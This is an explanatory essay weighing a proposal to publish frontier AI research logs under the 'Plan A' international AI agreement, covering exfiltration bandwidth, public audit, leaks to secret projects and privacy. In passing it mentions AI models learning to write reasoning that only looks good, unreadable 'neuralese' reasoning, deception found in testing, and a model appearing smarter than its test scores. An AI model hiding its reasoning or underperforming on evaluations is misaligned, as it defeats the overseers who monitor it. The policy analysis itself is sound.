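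Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that getting the weights out over the network would take decades. That could be right for a thief who has to hide, though one who could use the whole channel would get a one-terabyte model out in 12 days. Everything that leaves also goes into the public database, so filling the channel with unexplained data for that long would attract attention. If the thief could disguise the weights in only one six-hundredth of the traffic, the same model would take about 19 years.

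The limit also affects honest readers. The channel can carry 86.4 billion bytes a day, which would be roughly 14 billion words if it were all plain English text, at about six characters per word including the space. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so keeping up with the output would take about 120,000 people reading eight hours every day.

Public audit would therefore depend on AI readers and on people choosing well what to inspect. A two-page report of perhaps 6,000 characters would take less than a hundredth of a second to send out of the center, while the raw logs behind it could take hours, so most people would probably ask for the report. A careful reader could then request a random sample of passages from the logs to check whether the report described them fairly.

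The proposal is to auction the outgoing capacity. Whoever pays chooses what to release, and everyone else can then read it for free. This is good for the public but weakens the motive to pay, since a nonprofit that pays to release a dull but important log gets no more from it than a group that paid nothing. A company with something to hide might also buy up capacity and fill it with harmless files. Reserving part of the channel for safety questions would help with both problems, although somebody would have to decide which questions qualify.

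### The alternatives

The paper compares its proposal with three others. In Filtered Transparency, researchers and computers are inside a secure area, where government auditors write reports that both countries approve and which may be redacted. The researchers go home at night, so they could carry information out. Algorithmic Security prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on the site and stopping them from sending information out, so the rest of the world has to trust the auditors. Shut It All Down bans AI research that needs a lot of computing, which leaves little to inspect beyond the chips.

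| Option | New training runs? | Can the public judge the safety evidence? | Algorithmic knowledge that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Research Transparency | Yes | Yes, very well | About 67% |
| Filtered Transparency | Yes | Depends on the redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic Security | Yes | No | About 14% |
| Shut It All Down | No | Nothing new to judge | No new algorithms to leak |

The percentages are very rough guesses at how much of the companies' algorithmic progress would reach outsiders, including secret projects. They come from writers who say they are not security experts and would like some to make better forecasts. The estimate for publishing nearly everything is only two thirds because some progress is hard to pass on. A researcher can explain a new network design in an afternoon, but a huge collection of training exercises, or software tuned to one company's chips, is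 much harder to copy.

If the guesses are about right, Filtered Transparency already gives away almost half, because people remember what they worked on. Opening the research to everyone would add 20 percentage points to that. Compared with Algorithmic Security it would add 53, so the case for publishing depends a lot on whether governments could confine hundreds of researchers to a site for years, which the proposal treats as doubtful. The proposal prefers full publication mainly because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

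### Are many readers harder to fool?

A company that planned an illegal training run under Filtered Transparency would have to outwit a small and probably overworked team of auditors, and over time it could learn how they work. With public logs, it would also have to guess what analyses thousands of strangers might try, which would be massively harder, according to the proposal.

Suppose, for example, that each group of readers has a 1% chance of noticing a particular violation. Ten groups working independently have about a 10% chance of catching it, and 500 groups have more than a 99% chance. But if all 500 ask the same AI model to search the logs and the model overlooks the violation, they do little better than one group.

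The readers also need a reason to look, which most of the strangers who could have read xz Utils lacked. The plan addresses this well. In the Planned Obsolescence post on the proposal, Ajeya Cotra of METR points out that researchers at rival companies have the most relevant expertise and would be keen to expose a competitor. They could do so while the work was still going on, and regulators wouldn't have to write a rule for every edge case. For example, many companies have said they don't intend to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, since a model might learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. Several have then applied some of this pressure by accident, which rivals could check for if the training code were public.

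Rivals would be less useful as a check on a bad practice they all share. The authors expect AI companies to be biased against industry-wide rules, which is partly why they want academics and the public to see the evidence too.

Publication might also reduce the temptation to break the rules. The proposal's example is neuralese, the unreadable reasoning that METR asked the four companies about. A company that developed it might get a more capable model, but one that is harder to monitor. Today each company has a reason to try, because a competitor may be doing so in secret. If every result were published immediately, a company could see that nobody else was trying, and would gain little by going first.

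One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the proposal ignored the advantage of being first, which could be worth a lot even if competitors copied the method within weeks. Another expected companies to argue about what counts as "research," or to develop methods that work only with their private data or hardware. The same reader noted that people tend to invest too little in things they must give away. Under the proposal, that underinvestment is welcome because progress is meant to come mainly from more chips, which inspectors can count, rather than from new algorithms, which nobody can take back.

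Another reader noted that, according to a footnote in the plan, a cheat could hide forbidden research inside traffic that the monitors consider normal. Thousands of readers won't help if the evidence looks like an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. The plan aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute, but it has no comparable figure for how much research someone could conceal this way.

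### Leaks to secret projects

The most serious drawback is that staff on a secret project could also read the public database, which would give them nearly every new algorithm that can be written down. According to Astral Codex Ten, the proposal includes an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In its main example of cheating, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, when the world has around 200 million.

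A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that the staff would still be short of chips, with about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It estimates a roughly 10% chance that such a project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then.

Even 10% is high for an outcome the plan exists to prevent, and the figure is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects. The estimate also depends on compute staying scarce and important. If someone published an algorithm that needed a hundredth of the chips, the 500,000 hidden chips could do the work of 50 million.

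A related worry is that people could use published techniques to improve models whose weights are already public. They wouldn't need a secret data center, and no inspector could recall the copies of the weights.

One reader of the announcement instead wanted to restrict AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project replied that limiting what researchers may say would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still learn about any breakthrough, so either could use it in secret.

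Another reader objected that a published algorithm can't be made secret again, whereas a government that starts with filtered reports can publish more later. This is a good argument for starting with Filtered Transparency, at least until inspectors have shown that they can find hidden chips. But a small group of officials and company experts would then write the early rules, which may matter most.

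### Research that makes its owner look bad

The proposal itself raises the problem of "safety theater." If a company tested its model for deception and found some, it would have to publish the result where customers and journalists could see it, so it may run safer-looking tests instead. With filtered reports, only auditors and perhaps a few other companies would see the bad news, and the company would have less reason to fear looking for it.

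Outsiders could make up for part of this by buying compute and running the embarrassing tests themselves. But employees often know where a model behaves strangely before they have proof, and outsiders won't find that knowledge in the logs if employees have learned to raise their doubts only in conversation.

### Companies, governments and customers

The proposal predicts that the leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch will oppose it. A company whose main advantage is its algorithms would lose that advantage, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Even Cotra calls the plan "a very tall order" and thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely.

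Current practice gives little reason to expect otherwise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) found that training data and compute were among the things companies disclosed least. Total Research Transparency would open up the compute but only part of the data.

One of the authors told a skeptic that Plan A doesn't depend on this proposal and would work with weaker forms of transparency. That flexibility makes the deal easier to sign, but weaker transparency would reduce many of the benefits above. Under filtered reports, for instance, a company would again have a reason to develop neuralese and persuade the auditors that it was harmless.

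Another objection concerns customers' privacy. Governments would get physical access to inference centers' traffic, including people's conversations, to check that the centers run only approved models. The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, finds this alarming because nearly all business and politics would run through AI. The plan allows some services to promise immediate deletion of users' data, but it caps them at 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide, while services without that promise could use up to 100 billion. At those limits, about a millionth of the compute would be fully private.

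Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would have leading models and the public would know less about how those models were trained. He added that the plan could still work with a much larger private share. His reply is reassuring only if governments keep their word, and 1a3orn notes that the plan has elaborate measures to hold the two countries to the deal but few to make them follow the privacy rules.

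### No agreed way to settle a dispute

People may see the same research and still disagree about whether it is too dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job. This could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests done before release, since the model could change afterward. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice the results. Chinese regulators consider the work acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and bargain over the phone until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

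The transparency works perfectly in this story, but the decision still comes down to a heated argument. 1a3orn argues that an international agreement should give countries a procedure for resolving such disputes, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Without one, the last resort is the threat that holds Plan A together, which is that each country can destroy much of the other's AI hardware. In nuclear deterrence, radar stations can detect a missile launch, but here the warning would come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

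Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even this loose arrangement was better than what exists now. He is probably right that it would be an improvement, since today an American regulator might not hear about the Chinese result at all. But a government deciding whether to make its economy vulnerable to a rival will want to know the procedure before it signs.

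Another critic, Séb Krier, objected that under the plan "a cadre of elites decides which research directions are permissible." *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* included this in a list of his misrepresentations of the plan and answered that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research, on evidence that everyone could examine. A later revision removed the quotation from the list because it was less clear-cut than the others. Publishing the evidence would let people criticize the regulators, but the regulators would still decide which research to ban.

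### Evidence that people can explain away

The plan's appendix on how things could go wrong describes several failures that happen even though the monitoring works and the decision-makers have the information they need. Regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, or approve a safety argument because they want the project to succeed. In another case, a leader decides it is time to race ahead and dares other countries to respond.

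More readers could even make this worse by producing more warnings than officials can handle. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines academics writing to an American institute with 200 staff. They warn that an Indian model seems to have become smarter than its test scores suggest, and that the company's published method leaves out important details. The institute is also receiving many complaints about biased European models and a floating data center that harms fish. By the time it contacts India, two American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. Open-source maintainers face a similar problem when they receive too many bug reports, though the commenter grants that AI assistants would help the institute sort its mail.

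Under the proposal, officials would no longer judge alone. Independent groups could publish their own analyses of a safety argument, and judges and legislators could see whether a regulator was being reasonable or punishing a company it disliked. The threat of losing their chips is supposed to deter governments from openly breaking the deal. It has much less effect on an official who reads an ambiguous test result too hopefully, since that official doesn't think anyone is breaking the deal. The public record would show what evidence was available on the day of the decision, so a court could review the decision later, though the model might have been in use for months by then.
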